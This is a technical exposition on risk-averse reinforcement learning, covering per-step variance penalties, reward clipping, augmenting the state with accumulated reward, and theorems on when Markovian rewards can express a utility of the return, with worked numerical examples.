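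Zhang, Liu and Whiteson (2021), in *Mean-Variance Policy Iteration for Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, use the same per-step variance mainly because it is easier to optimise. Their objective is the average reward minus λ times this variance, which requires only the square of each reward. Earlier methods that target the variance of the return directly multiply the squared return of a whole episode by a sum of terms from every step, which makes their updates very noisy. Zhang and colleagues concede that the policy with the lowest per-step variance need not have the safest return, and rely on Bisi and colleagues' bound to limit the variance of the return.

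One obstacle remains. The penalty on each reward is its squared distance from the average reward, and that average changes whenever the policy does. Zhang and colleagues remove the dependence with the identity x² = max_y (2xy − y²), which replaces the squared average with a free number y. Their algorithm alternates between two steps:

1. Set y to the average reward of the current policy.
2. Hold y fixed and find the best policy for the reward r − λr² + 2λry.

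Neither step can lower the objective if it is carried out exactly. The second is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, so any standard algorithm can attempt it. (Luo and colleagues' maze experiments used this same modified reward.)

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on eight simulated robot tasks, adding random noise to every action. They compared it with TD3, the risk-neutral algorithm it builds on, and scored each agent by the mean of its whole-episode return minus the variance. The new method scored higher in six tasks and almost the same in the other two. The last column below shows how much the variance would have changed if every return had scaled in proportion to the mean.

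| Task | Change in mean return | Change in variance of return | Change from scaling alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | −3% | −71% | −6% |
| Swimmer | −2% | −53% | −4% |
| Inverted double pendulum | +1% | −41% | +2% |
| HalfCheetah | −44% | −98% | −69% |
| Ant | −53% | −96% | −78% |
| Walker2d | −55% | −88% | −80% |

The first three results are good evidence that a per-step penalty can make totals safer with little loss of return, but in Walker2d most of the reduction could have come from earning less. The choice of learning algorithm also matters a great deal. Zhang and colleagues' implementation of Bisi and colleagues' method has the same objective, yet its returns varied more than TD3's in four of the eight tasks. Three older methods that target the variance of the return learned almost nothing, except for one method in one task. This supports the claim that the per-step objective is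 easier to learn, at least compared with methods published between 2012 and 2018.

Cacciamani and colleagues accept that timing matters to a bank, which has to plan its budget and financing, but, like Luo and colleagues, object to penalising swings that the bank can foresee. Their objective therefore compares each reward with the average for its own step, m_t, under the current policy:

E[G] − λ·E[Σ γᵗ(r_t − m_t)²]

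Reward volatility uses one average for all steps. In the two-step task where it led the agent to choose a = ¼, the new objective leads to a = 0, which removes all the randomness. The targets m_t depend on the policy, so no fixed per-step function gives this objective. But if the targets are fixed, this becomes an ordinary problem with a concave reward at each step, and an outer search can look for the best targets.

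If the number of steps n is fixed and there is no discounting, the new measure also limits the variance of the return:

Var(G) ≤ n × Σ Var(r_t)

This holds because the square of a sum of n deviations is at most n times the sum of their squares. The limit fails if the episode length is random, as with the machine that gives a reward of 1 per step until it breaks.

Cacciamani and colleagues first apply the objective to the sale of a million shares over five days. Selling quickly lowers the price, but selling slowly exposes the trader to market movements. Under reward volatility, even an extremely risk-averse agent never sells everything at once, because that would concentrate the loss in the first step. Under the new objective, the best plan shifts from spreading the sale evenly to selling immediately as risk aversion rises, which agrees with the standard theory of such trades.

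The results are less sensible in a grid world where each move gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 35 and hitting an obstacle gives −35. With moderate risk aversion, the agent takes a risky corridor and then wastes two moves beside the goal. Random slips often delay the agent, so the target for the fourth step is low, and a reward of 35 that early would count as a large deviation from it. Changing the penalty removed only some of these detours. Cacciamani and colleagues recommend the method for problems where the timing of rewards is predictable, as it is in the share sale but not in the grid.

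### Episodes with a single reward

Per-step utility does control risk in the total when each episode has only one non-zero reward, as in a board game scored only at the end, provided u(0) = 0 and there is no discounting. Language model training can have this form. The model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a separate reward model scores the finished answer once.

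Suppose one version of the model always writes answers that score 4, while another scores 9 or 0 with equal chance. The second has the higher mean, 4.5, but the average square root is 2 for the first and 1.5 for the second. Training on the square root of the score therefore favours the steadier version. It also gives more weight to improving weak answers, because a small improvement to an answer that scores 1 counts about three times as much as the same improvement to one that scores 9.

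The condition u(0) = 0 matters if the developer applies u at every token. Exponential utility has u(0) = −1, so each token before the last would receive a reward of −1 and the model would learn to write short answers. Transforming only the final score avoids this. The two objectives also differ if the developer adds a penalty at each token or scores every turn of a conversation, because the episode then has several non-zero rewards.

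A similar choice arises when several reward models score one answer, for example for helpfulness and harmlessness. An answer with scores of 4 and 0 has the same total as one with 2 and 2. If the developer takes the square root of each score before adding, the balanced answer gets 2.83 and the other gets 2, but if the developer adds first, the two answers tie. Richard's definition also applies here, with the two qualities as the attributes instead of two periods.

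### Clipping and compression

Developers of game-playing agents often shrink large rewards to keep learning stable, because scores differ enormously between games and a very large reward can change the agent's estimates sharply. Clipping replaces every reward above 1 with 1 and every reward below −1 with −1. Logarithmic compression replaces a reward r with log(1 + |r|) and keeps the original sign. The agent then maximises the sum of the transformed rewards, so its objective changes even if the developer didn't intend it to.

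| Choice | Mean return | Clipped value | Log value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward of 100 | 100 | 1 | 4.6 |
| Ten rewards of 5 | 50 | 10 | 17.9 |
| A sure loss of 10 | −10 | −1 | −2.4 |
| A 10% chance of losing 200 | −20 | −0.1 | −0.5 |

For gains, both methods favour many small rewards over one large one, as other concave rewards do. For losses, they encourage risk-taking. Both curves flatten as losses grow, so they are not concave below zero, and the agent chooses a gamble over a sure loss even though the gamble loses twice as much on average.

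Clipping does no harm if every reward already lies between −1 and 1, or if every reward is either 0 or the same fixed amount. In other games, a developer can divide all of a game's rewards by one positive constant, which never changes the ranking. This puts different games on a similar scale, but a rare reward that is a thousand times larger than the rest stays that much larger.

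## How does adding accumulated reward to the state solve the problem?

Suppose an agent collects reward in two steps and values the total by its square root. The first step pays 0 or 9 with equal chance, and the agent has no influence on it. In the second step, the agent can take a sure 3 or a gamble that pays 0 or 7 with equal chance. The better option depends on the first payment:

| First payment | Expected utility of the sure 3 | Expected utility of the gamble | Better option |
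|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.732 | 1.323 | Sure 3 |
| 9 | 3.464 | 3.5 | Gamble |

If the first payment was 0, the gamble could leave the agent with nothing, but if it was 9, the agent ends with at least 9. The square root is nearly straight between 9 and 16, so the gamble's higher mean (3.5 instead of 3) outweighs its risk.

A policy that takes the sure 3 after 0 and gambles after 9 has an expected utility of 2.616, compared with 2.598 for always taking the sure 3 and 2.411 for always gambling. The environment's state in the second step is the same after either payment, so a stationary policy based on that state alone cannot choose differently after 0 and after 9. Picking at random between the two options gives an expected utility between 2.411 and 2.598. A risk-neutral agent always gambles. An agent that applies the square root to each reward separately always takes the sure 3, since √3 exceeds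 ½√7 regardless of the first payment.

The agent needs only one more number in its state, the accumulated reward y. The two options are equally good when √(y + 3) = ½√y + ½√(y + 7), which happens at y = 3.125. The agent should take the sure 3 below that value and gamble above it.

### Working backwards from the final total

Bäuerle and Rieder add the accumulated reward, y, to the state. The new state is a pair (x, y), where x is the environment's state, and each reward r in the original task changes y to y + r. In the new task, the agent receives no reward until the end, when it receives U(y). The expected value of this final reward is E[U(G)], the utility of return, so the new task is an ordinary Markov decision process with the objective the designer wanted.

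Let V_n(x, y) be the best expected utility of the final total when the agent is in state x, has collected y and has n steps left. With no steps left, nothing more can happen:

V₀(x, y) = U(y)

With n steps left, the final total is y, plus the current reward r, plus all later rewards. Adding the first two together gives (y + r) plus all later rewards. So after one step the agent faces the same kind of problem again, with n − 1 steps left, a new state X′ and y + r already collected. The best it can expect from there is V_{n−1}(X′, y + r), which gives

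V_n(x, y) = maxₐ E[V_{n−1}(X′, y + r)]

The ordinary Bellman equation adds the reward to the value of the next state. When the state includes accumulated reward, the reward becomes part of the next state instead. The recursion therefore doesn't have to split U(G) into current and future parts, which was the obstacle with a curved U.

In the example, we solve the last step first. With y = 0, the agent compares √3 with ½√7 and takes the sure 3, so V₁ = 1.732. With y = 9, it compares √12 with ½√9 + ½√16 and takes the gamble, so V₁ = 3.5. The first step involves no choice, so V₂ is the average of these two values, 2.616, as before.

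With a choice at every step, the recursion also captures how the first choice affects the second. Suppose the prospecting robot makes two trips, with no discounting between them. Searching far pays 0 or 4 with equal chance. Searching nearby pays 1 with 90% probability and 5 with 10%. Before the second trip, the robot can have 0, 1, 4 or 5:

| Collected before the last trip | Search far | Search nearby | Better option |
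|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.124 | Nearby |
| 1 | 1.618 | 1.518 | Far |
| 4 | 2.414 | 2.312 | Far |
| 5 | 2.618 | 2.521 | Far |

For the first trip, searching far is worth ½ × 1.124 + ½ × 2.414 = 1.769, and searching nearby is worth 0.9 × 1.618 + 0.1 × 2.618 = 1.718. The robot should search far first, then search nearby if it found nothing and far again if it found a deposit. With nothing collected, it searches nearby when it has one trip left but far when it has two, because with two it can still make the safer search if the first trip fails. The best action can thus depend on the number of steps left as well as on x and y.

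The recursion must use the reward the agent actually receives, not its average. Bäuerle and Rieder first write the recursion for amounts that depend only on the state and action, then note that it also works for amounts that depend on the next state. In the opening example, a planner that replaced the first payment with its mean of 4.5 would set y above 3.125 in every run and so would always gamble, which gives the lowest score of the three policies.

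Laschos, Seidel and Obermayer (2019) point out in *Multivariate Utility Optimization* that the augmented task can be solved with any numerical method for standard Markov decision processes with a reward at the end, so a designer does not need a special solver.

### Why the rest of the history does not matter

Two agents can reach the same state with the same accumulated reward by different routes. Suppose one earned 9 in a single step, the other earned 3 in each of three steps, and both have five steps left. By the Markov property, any plan for those five steps gives both agents the same probability of each sequence of future rewards. Each agent's final utility is U(9 + future rewards), so any plan has the same expected utility for both, and the same plan is best for both.

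After collecting reward y, the agent in effect evaluates the rest of the task with a new utility function, U(y + x), where x is the reward still to come. The past has no other influence on what it should do.

Tracking the accumulated reward y can require far fewer states than tracking the full sequence of rewards. If each of 20 steps gives a reward of 0 or 1, there are 1,048,576 possible sequences but only 21 possible totals. The reduction depends on how often different sequences share a total. If each step instead gave either 0 or an amount that doubled from step to step (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on), every sequence would have a different total, and y would determine the entire sequence.

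Bäuerle and Ott (2011), in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria*, gave a formal proof for a related objective three years before Bäuerle and Rieder's paper. They minimise the average cost over the worst share of runs, for example the worst 5%, a measure known in finance as Average-Value-at-Risk. If X is the total cost and τ is 0.95 for the worst 5%, this average equals

min over s of { s + E[max(X − s, 0)] / (1 − τ) }

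For four equally likely costs of 1, 2, 3 and 10 and τ = ½, the worst half has a mean of 6.5. The formula gives the same number at s = 3, since the expected excess over 3 is 7/4 and 3 + (7/4)/(½) = 6.5.

Once s is fixed, the agent only has to minimise the expected excess of its total cost over s. This is an expected utility of the total, with a function that is flat up to s and linear beyond it. The agent therefore tracks how much of the threshold remains. Each cost c changes s to s − c, or to (s − c)/γ with discounting, where dividing by γ expresses the remaining threshold in the next step's units. The designer solves this problem for every starting s and then chooses the s with the lowest result.

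The proof compares policies that use only the state and the remaining threshold with policies that use the full history. The second set contains the first and is strictly larger, but it doesn't achieve a better value. This is because the state and threshold together form the current state of an ordinary Markov decision process, where knowing more than the current state never improves the best achievable value. Bäuerle and Ott call the threshold a "sufficient statistic", meaning that it holds everything from the past needed for the decision.

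The general idea appears earlier in Kreps (1977), *Decision Problems with Expected Utility Critera, I*, which studied agents that maximise the expectation of an arbitrary utility function of the whole sequence of states. Because any detail of the past might affect such a utility, Kreps introduced a "summary space", which Bäuerle and Rieder credit as the source of their own extra variable. A summary can replace the history only if the agent can update it from its old value and the latest event, and the final utility depends on the past only through the summary.

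What the agent must remember about past rewards depends on the objective. For utility of return, the environment's state and the accumulated reward y are enough. If the designer cared about the largest single reward, the agent would need to remember the largest reward so far instead of y. If the designer cared about the largest drop in total reward from a previous peak, the agent would need the current total, its peak and the largest drop so far.

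Keeping y also prevents the agent from being dynamically inconsistent, as it would be if it restarted its sum at zero. Each V_n is computed assuming the best continuation from every (x, y), so the agent has no reason to abandon its plan later. In the opening example, it would take the sure 3 after receiving a 9 only if it left the 9 out of its sum.

### Adding a discount weight

With discounting, the agent also needs to know how much weight the current reward carries. Bäuerle and Rieder add another variable, z, which starts at 1 and becomes γz after every step. (They write β for the discount factor.) A reward r then adds zr to y, and the recursion becomes

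V₀(x, y, z) = U(y)

V_n(x, y, z) = maxₐ E[V_{n−1}(X′, y + zr, γz)]

The agent starts at (x, 0, 1). Without discounting, z stays at 1 and can be dropped from the state. Some later papers use a rescaled version of y, called stock.

An agent choosing between a sure 3 and an even chance of 0 or 7 should gamble once its accumulated reward y exceeds 3.125z. When z has fallen to ½, the options become a sure 1.5 and an even chance of 0 or 3.5, so the agent should gamble once y exceeds about 1.56. The threshold is lower because smaller stakes call for less caution when the accumulated reward is the same.

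Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz use the prospecting robot to show that the discount weight can change the best action by itself. They give the robot exponential utility with λ = 1, so that accumulated reward has no effect on its choice, and keep γ = ½, so z is 1 on the first trip, ¼ on the second (two steps later) and 1/16 on the third. The certainty equivalents below include the discount weight:

| Trip | z | Search far | Search nearby | Better option |
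|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.68 | 1.10 | Nearby |
| Second | ¼ | 0.38 | 0.32 | Far |

The best policy is to search nearby on the first trip and far on every later one, because discounting shrinks the later gambles and exponential utility is almost risk-neutral for small gambles. The robot starts every trip from the same base but chooses differently on the first, so this policy is not stationary in the original states. In the augmented state it is a single fixed rule, under which the robot searches nearby when z is above about 0.456 and far otherwise.

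After t steps, z equals γ^t, so knowing z is equivalent to knowing how many steps have been taken. When the task has a fixed length and the agent always starts with z = 1, the number of steps left already determines z. Including z matters most when the task has no last step, because the agent can then use the same rule f(x, y, z) at every step.

### Tasks that never end

The recursion starts from the final step, and an endless task has none. Bäuerle and Rieder get around this by putting limits on the rewards that the calculation has not reached yet. Suppose every reward lies between r_min and r_max, both positive. From a point where the agent has collected y and the discount weight is z, the remaining rewards add at least z·r_min/(1 − γ) and at most z·r_max/(1 − γ) to the total. The best expected utility must therefore lie between

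U(y + z·r_min/(1 − γ)) and U(y + z·r_max/(1 − γ))

A planner can apply the recursion to both limits. After n passes, the lower limit equals the best expected utility if the agent acts for n steps and then receives the minimum reward forever. The upper limit is the same, but with the maximum reward forever. Each pass replaces one step of assumed reward with a step in which the agent chooses an action, so the lower limit never falls and the upper limit never rises. Both converge to the true value.

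Discounting determines the speed of convergence. After n passes, the totals under the two assumptions about the unseen rewards differ by γⁿ·z·(r_max − r_min)/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, rewards between 1 and 4 and the agent at its starting point, the difference is 30 before the first pass, 3.6 after 20 passes, 0.15 after 50 and 0.0008 after 100. The square root has a slope of at most 0.16 here, because every possible total is at least 10. So after 50 passes the limits on the expected utility are at most 0.024 apart. The planner can compute this bound without knowing the true value, and can stop when the gap is small enough.

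The true value satisfies

V(x, y, z) = maxₐ E[V(X′, y + zr, γz)]

and Bäuerle and Rieder prove that it is the only solution between the two limits, within a class of functions that are suitably continuous and increase with y and z. The limits are necessary. No reward appears outside V in this equation, so a function that equals 7 everywhere satisfies it too. The ordinary discounted Bellman equation doesn't have this problem, because γ multiplies the next value and shrinks any error at each pass. In the augmented equation, γ only changes the weight of later rewards, and the convergence has to come from the fact that those rewards eventually make almost no difference to the total.

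Choosing the best action at each (x, y, z) gives an optimal policy that uses the same rule at every time step. A planner can also start with any rule, calculate its value and switch to better actions wherever they exist. Bäuerle and Rieder show that repeating this never makes the policy worse and that the policy's value converges to the optimum.

The theorem has several conditions:

- γ is below 1, and every one-step amount lies between two fixed positive numbers.
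- U is continuous, strictly increasing and either concave or convex.
- The set of available actions is compact and changes with the state in a suitably continuous way. Compactness rules out cases where actions get better and better without any best one.
- The rewards and transition probabilities satisfy mild continuity conditions.

A task with finitely many states and actions automatically meets the conditions on actions, rewards and transitions, except that its rewards might not all be positive. A designer can fix this by adding a constant to every reward. If rewards lie between −1 and 2, adding 2 to each makes them positive and raises every endless return by 2/(1 − γ). Subtracting that amount inside U keeps the ranking of policies the same. U must be defined for every original return that can occur, so this works for exponential utility but not for square-root utility when returns can be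 negative.

Laschos and colleagues remove the condition that U must be concave or convex. Their proof relies only on continuity, which ensures that over a bounded range of totals, a small enough change in the total changes U only slightly. U can therefore be S-shaped, for example, which a designer might want for an agent that is risk-seeking below some target and risk-averse above it. Neither theorem covers endless tasks without discounting, where the total may be infinite. Bäuerle and Rieder analyse long-run averages separately.

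### Costs instead of rewards

Most of the formulas in Bäuerle and Rieder's paper are for costs, where risk aversion requires a convex U. Combining a cost formula with a concave U, such as the square root, produces a risk-seeking agent. For example, suppose an agent that minimises expected utility must choose between a sure cost of 2 and an even chance of 0 or 4. If U is the square, the sure cost scores 4 and the gamble scores 8, so the agent accepts the sure cost. If U is the square root, the sure cost scores 1.41 and the gamble scores 1, so the agent gambles.

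Replacing each cost c with the reward −c, and U(x) with −U(−x), turns a cost problem into a reward problem. A convex increasing U then becomes a concave increasing one. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz treat the infinite-horizon case in full for rewards and a concave utility, and also allow zero rewards.

### The casino game

Sometimes the original state already contains the accumulated reward. Bäuerle and Rieder illustrate their method with a gambler who plays a fixed number of independent games. Before each game, she stakes any part of her capital. With probability p she wins an amount equal to her stake, and otherwise she loses the stake. She aims to maximise the expected utility of her final capital.

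The reward from each game is the change in her capital, so her current capital equals her starting capital plus all rewards so far. The state x therefore does the work of y, and the agent needs no extra variable. The recursion is simply

V_n(x) = max over a of { p·V_{n−1}(x + ax) + (1 − p)·V_{n−1}(x − ax) }

where a is the fraction of her capital that she stakes. For a power utility xᵏ with k between 0 and 1, the best fraction turns out to be the same at every level of capital and for any number of games left. It maximises

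p(1 + a)ᵏ + (1 − p)(1 − a)ᵏ

Setting the derivative to zero gives

(1 + a)/(1 − a) = (p/(1 − p))^(1/(1−k))

when p is above ½. If p is ½ or less, she stakes nothing. At p = 0.6, the ratio p/(1 − p) is 1.5. For the square root, k = ½, so the right-hand side is 1.5² = 2.25 and a = 1.25/3.25, or about 38%. As k approaches 0, the solution approaches the one for logarithmic utility, a = 2p − 1, which is 20%.

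The next table shows the results of these stakes over ten games for a gambler who starts with 1. The last column is for a run with six wins and four losses, the most likely outcome.

| Utility of final capital | Stake at p = 0.6 | Mean final capital | Final capital after six wins and four losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm | 20% | 1.48 | 1.22 |
| Cube root | 30% | 1.77 | 1.16 |
| Square root | 38% | 2.10 | 1.01 |
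| Power ⅔ | 54% | 2.80 | 0.59 |
| Linear (risk-neutral) | 100% | 6.19 | 0 |

The risk-neutral gambler has by far the highest mean, but she loses everything unless she wins all ten games, which happens in 0.6% of runs. A less concave utility gives a higher mean but a worse typical result. A gambler with a convex utility takes even more risk. If her utility is the square of her capital, she stakes everything whenever p exceeds ¼, even though the game loses money on average when p is below ½.

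She stakes a constant fraction of her capital, so the amount she stakes still depends on her accumulated reward. With square-root utility, she risks 38 when she has 100 and 385 when she has 1,000. If the game hid her capital from her, she could not follow the best policy.

Many other tasks have a state of this kind, such as a video game that displays the score or a trading account with a visible balance. The designer should check that the balance equals a fixed starting amount plus the accumulated reward. If the agent can withdraw money and withdrawals don't count as negative reward, two agents with the same balance may have different accumulated rewards and need different actions.

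### Several totals and hidden information

A designer may care about several kinds of reward or cost, each with its own curve. Laschos and colleagues extend the method to this case by adding a running total for each. In their example, an investor splits one unit of wealth between two assets every round. Each asset independently has a 50% chance of incurring a cost proportional to the amount invested in it, in gold for the first asset and silver for the second. The investor minimises the expected value of g² + μs, where g and s are the total costs in gold and silver and μ is between 0 and 2.

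The squared term makes the investor risk-averse about gold, while the linear term leaves them risk-neutral about silver. However many rounds are left, the best share for the gold asset is μ/2 − g, or zero if that is negative. If μ = 1, the investor puts half of their wealth into the gold asset each round until it first incurs a cost. That cost raises g to ½, and the investor puts everything into the silver asset from then on. The silver total s never affects the decision because the objective is linear in s, so past silver costs add the same constant to every option.

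All of this assumes the agent can see both the environment's state and its own rewards. When the state is hidden, a risk-neutral agent can plan with its belief, a probability for each possible state given what it has observed. Laschos and colleagues explain that this belief is not enough to maximize expected utility of return. If the agent cannot see its rewards, adding a separate belief about y is not enough either, because y and the state may be linked.

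A variant of the opening example shows why. An agent has received a reward of either 0 or 9 but doesn't know which. The environment is in one of two equally likely hidden states, A or B. The agent can take a certain reward of 3, which has an expected utility of 2.598, or a bet that gives 7 in state A and nothing in state B.

| Where the 9 came from | Final total if the agent bets | Expected utility of the bet | Better option |
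|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 16 in A, 0 in B | 2 | Sure 3 |
| State B | 7 in A, 9 in B | 2.823 | Bet |

In both rows, the agent's beliefs about the hidden state and the first payment are each 50–50. But in the second row the bet pays exactly when the first payment was low, so it works as insurance. The agent therefore has to track the joint distribution of the hidden state and the accumulated reward.

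Laschos and colleagues describe this as the approach Bäuerle and Rieder took in later work on hidden states. With 10 hidden states and 100 possible levels of y, it requires the agent to keep 1,000 probabilities instead of 10. Laschos and colleagues offer a smaller representation for utilities that are sums of a few exponentials. The simplest remedy, though, is to let the agent observe its rewards. It then knows y exactly and needs only y and its belief about the hidden state, provided it also updates that belief using each reward.

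## Can any per-step reward express utility of the total?

In the recursion over accumulated reward, the agent receives its only reward, U(y), at the end of the task. A designer may prefer to give the agent feedback through a reward at every step. A per-step reward that depends only on the original state, the action and the reward just received cannot in general express a curved utility of the return, but a simple formula works for every U if the per-step reward can also depend on accumulated reward.

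### Splitting a utility into two parts

Suppose a task has two steps, and the designer wants to split the utility of the total into a function of the first reward and a function of the second:

U(r₁ + r₂) = v₁(r₁) + v₂(r₂)

for all rewards r₁ and r₂. Setting r₂ = 0 gives v₁(r₁) = U(r₁) − v₂(0), and setting r₁ = 0 gives v₂(r₂) = U(r₂) − v₁(0). Since v₁(0) + v₂(0) = U(0), substituting both back gives

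U(r₁ + r₂) = U(r₁) + U(r₂) − U(0)

So the function W(x) = U(x) − U(0) satisfies W(a + b) = W(a) + W(b). Multiplying x by any rational number therefore multiplies W(x) by the same number. If U is continuous, this holds for all real numbers, so U(x) = U(0) + kx for some constant k. Such a function is called affine, and an agent with an increasing affine utility is risk-neutral.

For example, if utility is the square root of the total reward, a second reward of 7 adds about 2.65 to utility when the first reward was 0 but only 1 when the first was 9, so no single value of v₂(7) can equal both.

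U must still be affine even if the designer only needs the two sides to rank gambles in the same way, not to be equal. By a theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, two expected utilities that rank all gambles identically differ only by a positive factor and a constant. If v₁ + v₂ ranked every gamble over pairs of rewards as U does, it would therefore equal a + bU(r₁ + r₂), and U would be affine by the argument above.

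### Skalse and Abate's theorem

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, start from a weaker requirement that involves no gambles at all. They consider endless discounted tasks in which the reward depends on the current state and action. A trajectory is an infinite sequence of states and actions. Let G₁ be the return under the original reward function and G₂ the return under a new one with the same discount factor. Their theorem states that if γ is at least 0.5 and the two returns rank all trajectories in the same order, then

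G₁ = b·G₂ + a

for some constant a and some positive b. The new reward function must therefore rank gambles exactly as the original one does. Conversely, any reward function that changes the agent's choices between gambles must also rank some sure returns wrongly. The per-step square root did this when it preferred a sure 2 in two parts to a sure 3 in one.

A task with three possible rewards, 0, 1 and 4, shows why the theorem holds. An agent that receives 1 at every step has the same return as one that receives 4 on a quarter of the steps and 0 on the rest, provided that "a quarter" takes account of the discount weights. If the new reward function ranks trajectories correctly, it must also make these two equal, so

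v(1) = ¾v(0) + ¼v(4)

The values for 0 and 4 therefore determine the value for 1, and the same argument applies to any other reward between the extremes. The square root gives 0, 1 and 2 for rewards of 0, 1 and 4, but the value for 1 would have to be 0.5.

The condition on γ ensures that some choice of steps carries exactly a quarter of the weight. With γ = ½, the steps have weights 1, ½, ¼ and so on, and choosing steps amounts to writing the required share in binary. With γ = ⅓, the first step carries two thirds of the total weight, so no choice of steps carries a share between one third and two thirds.

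Skalse and Abate leave open whether the theorem needs this condition, but an example shows that it needs some lower limit on γ. Suppose γ = 0.1 and each reward is 0, 1 or 2. The first step on which two trajectories' rewards differ then decides which return is higher, because the difference at that step is at least 1 and all later rewards together are worth at most 0.22 when discounted to that step. Replacing each reward with its square root preserves the ranking of all trajectories, since the smallest difference is then 0.41 and later rewards are worth at most 0.16. Yet the discounted sum of the square roots is not an affine function of the original return. This exception matters little in practice because γ is typically 0.9 or more, as Skalse and Abate note.

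From the theorem, they conclude that no reward function of this kind has a return equal to the exponential, power, logarithmic or quadratic utility of the original return. (They print exponential utility as 1 − e^(αc) with α above 0, which decreases as reward increases. The risk-averse form is −exp(−λx), and their result covers it because it allows any non-zero α.)

### Exceptions to the theorem

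The theorem covers all sequences of states and actions, including those the environment can never produce. In a tree-shaped environment, only one route leads to each state, so the state determines how much reward the agent has collected. Skalse and Abate point out that a per-step reward can then express any function of the return. They consider this exception unimportant because the designer would need detailed knowledge of the environment, and the reward function would not carry over to another environment.

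That objection is persuasive for a maze the designer has never seen, but not for the casino game, where the gambler's capital is part of the state. The designer can set the reward at each step to the change in the utility of her capital without knowing the odds, and the same formula works in any casino that shows the balance.

Skalse and Abate also require the reward function to rank all policies correctly, not only to make the right policy optimal, because learning algorithms rarely find the best policy in a complex environment. If only the optimal policy mattered, a designer could make any deterministic stationary policy optimal by giving a reward of 0 for the actions it takes and −1 for all others, but the designer would have to know the policy in advance. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, give efficient algorithms that determine whether a suitable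 reward function exists for a given task and construct one if it does.

Even this weaker aim cannot be met when the best policy depends on accumulated reward. In the earlier square-root example, the best policy takes the sure 3 after a first reward of 0 and the gamble on 0 or 7 after a 9, but the original state is the same in both cases. A reward function based on that state must therefore favour the sure 3 both times, favour the gamble both times, or make them equal both times. If they are equal, the best policy gets the same score as the policy that always gambles, which is the worst of the three compared earlier.

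### The axioms behind summed rewards

The reward hypothesis, put forward by the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton, is the claim that all goals can be well thought of as maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. Several researchers have asked what an agent's preferences must be like for this to be true. They start from the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms:

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two gambles.
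- Transitivity: its preferences contain no cycles.
- Independence: mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, doesn't reverse the preference between them.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

Expected utility of return satisfies all four, whatever the shape of U. The conflict with per-step rewards must therefore come from an additional axiom.

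Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, add memorylessness, which requires that an agent comparing two futures from the same state can ignore how it got there. Square-root utility violates this, because a past reward of 9 reverses the choice between the sure 3 and the gamble. They prove that preferences satisfying all five axioms have a utility of the form

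u(step, then rest) = r + m·u(rest)

where the reward r and the positive multiplier m depend only on the step. An ordinary undiscounted sum requires m = 1 everywhere, and therefore a stronger axiom.

Exponential utility is memoryless when there is no discounting. Shifted to start at zero, it satisfies

1 − e^(−λ(r+g)) = (1 − e^(−λr)) + e^(−λr)·(1 − e^(−λg))

where g is the reward still to come. The step's reward is 1 − e^(−λr) and its multiplier is e^(−λr). This doesn't contradict Skalse and Abate, who keep the discount factor fixed, whereas here it changes with the reward. Pitis had argued in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) that discount factors should be allowed to vary with the state and action, because a fixed one cannot capture all rational preferences.

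*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin et al., 2022) replaces memorylessness with a condition that covers discounted, undiscounted and long-run average rewards. Under this condition, adding the same first step to two futures multiplies the difference between their utilities by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends only on that step. The paper proves that a reward function with this step-dependent discounting exists exactly when preferences satisfy the condition and the four basic axioms.

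Under square-root utility, the sure 3 has a utility 0.409 higher than the gamble when there is no earlier reward, but 0.036 lower after a reward of 9. To match this reversal, the discount factor for that first step would have to be about −0.09. Discount factors can't be negative, so letting them vary doesn't help.

When the discount factor is 1, Bowling and colleagues restate their condition using a coin toss between two futures: the agent must be indifferent to which future has an extra step added in front of it. Suppose the futures pay 7 and 0, and the extra step pays 9. Adding the step to the better future gives an even chance of 16 or 0, with an expected square root of 2. Adding it to the worse one gives an even chance of 7 or 9, with an expected square root of 2.82. An agent with square-root utility therefore prefers the second arrangement, which is correlation aversion again, while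 an undiscounted sum of per-step rewards requires indifference between the two.

Bowling and colleagues illustrate a risk-sensitive goal with an agent that maximises its mean return minus a penalty on the variance. The agent receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses between a further 0 and 1. If the penalty is more than 2 per unit of variance, its best policy is to choose the opposite of what it received. They attribute the problem to their fifth axiom and say that augmenting the state can overcome it. A larger state allows the agent to follow this policy, but the objective also violates independence. At the same penalty, the agent prefers 1 to 0 but prefers a sure 0 to a coin flip between the two. Square-root utility is a cleaner example because it satisfies the four basic axioms.

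If preferences satisfy only those four, a per-step reward still exists, but it may depend on the entire history. Bowling and colleagues define it as the utility of the history including the latest step, minus the utility of the history before that step. They warn that an agent with limited memory may not be able to compute this reward. For utility of return, however, the total collected so far is the only part of the history that affects the reward.

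### The incremental utility reward

Applied to utility of return, this definition gives the incremental utility reward. If the agent has collected y and now receives r, its new reward is

U(y + r) − U(y)

Write y_t for the accumulated reward before step t, starting from y₀ = 0. Over n steps without discounting, the new rewards add up to

[U(y₁) − U(y₀)] + [U(y₂) − U(y₁)] + … + [U(y_n) − U(y_{n−1})] = U(G) − U(0)

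The terms between the first and the last each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. U(0) is the same for every policy, so maximising the expected sum of these rewards is the same as maximising E[U(G)].

The table compares this reward with the per-step square root in the choice between the sure 3 and the gamble:

| Reward function | Collected so far | Sure 3 | Gamble on 0 or 7 | Better option |
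|---|---|---|---|---|
| √r | 0 | 1.732 | 1.323 | Sure 3 |
| √r | 9 | 1.732 | 1.323 | Sure 3 |
| √(y + r) − √y | 0 | 1.732 | 1.323 | Sure 3 |
| √(y + r) − √y | 9 | 0.464 | 0.5 | Gamble |

The two functions agree when the agent has no accumulated reward. After a reward of 9, the sure 3 earns an incremental reward of √12 − √9 = 0.464. The gamble earns 0 half the time and √16 − √9 = 1 otherwise, for an average of 0.5.

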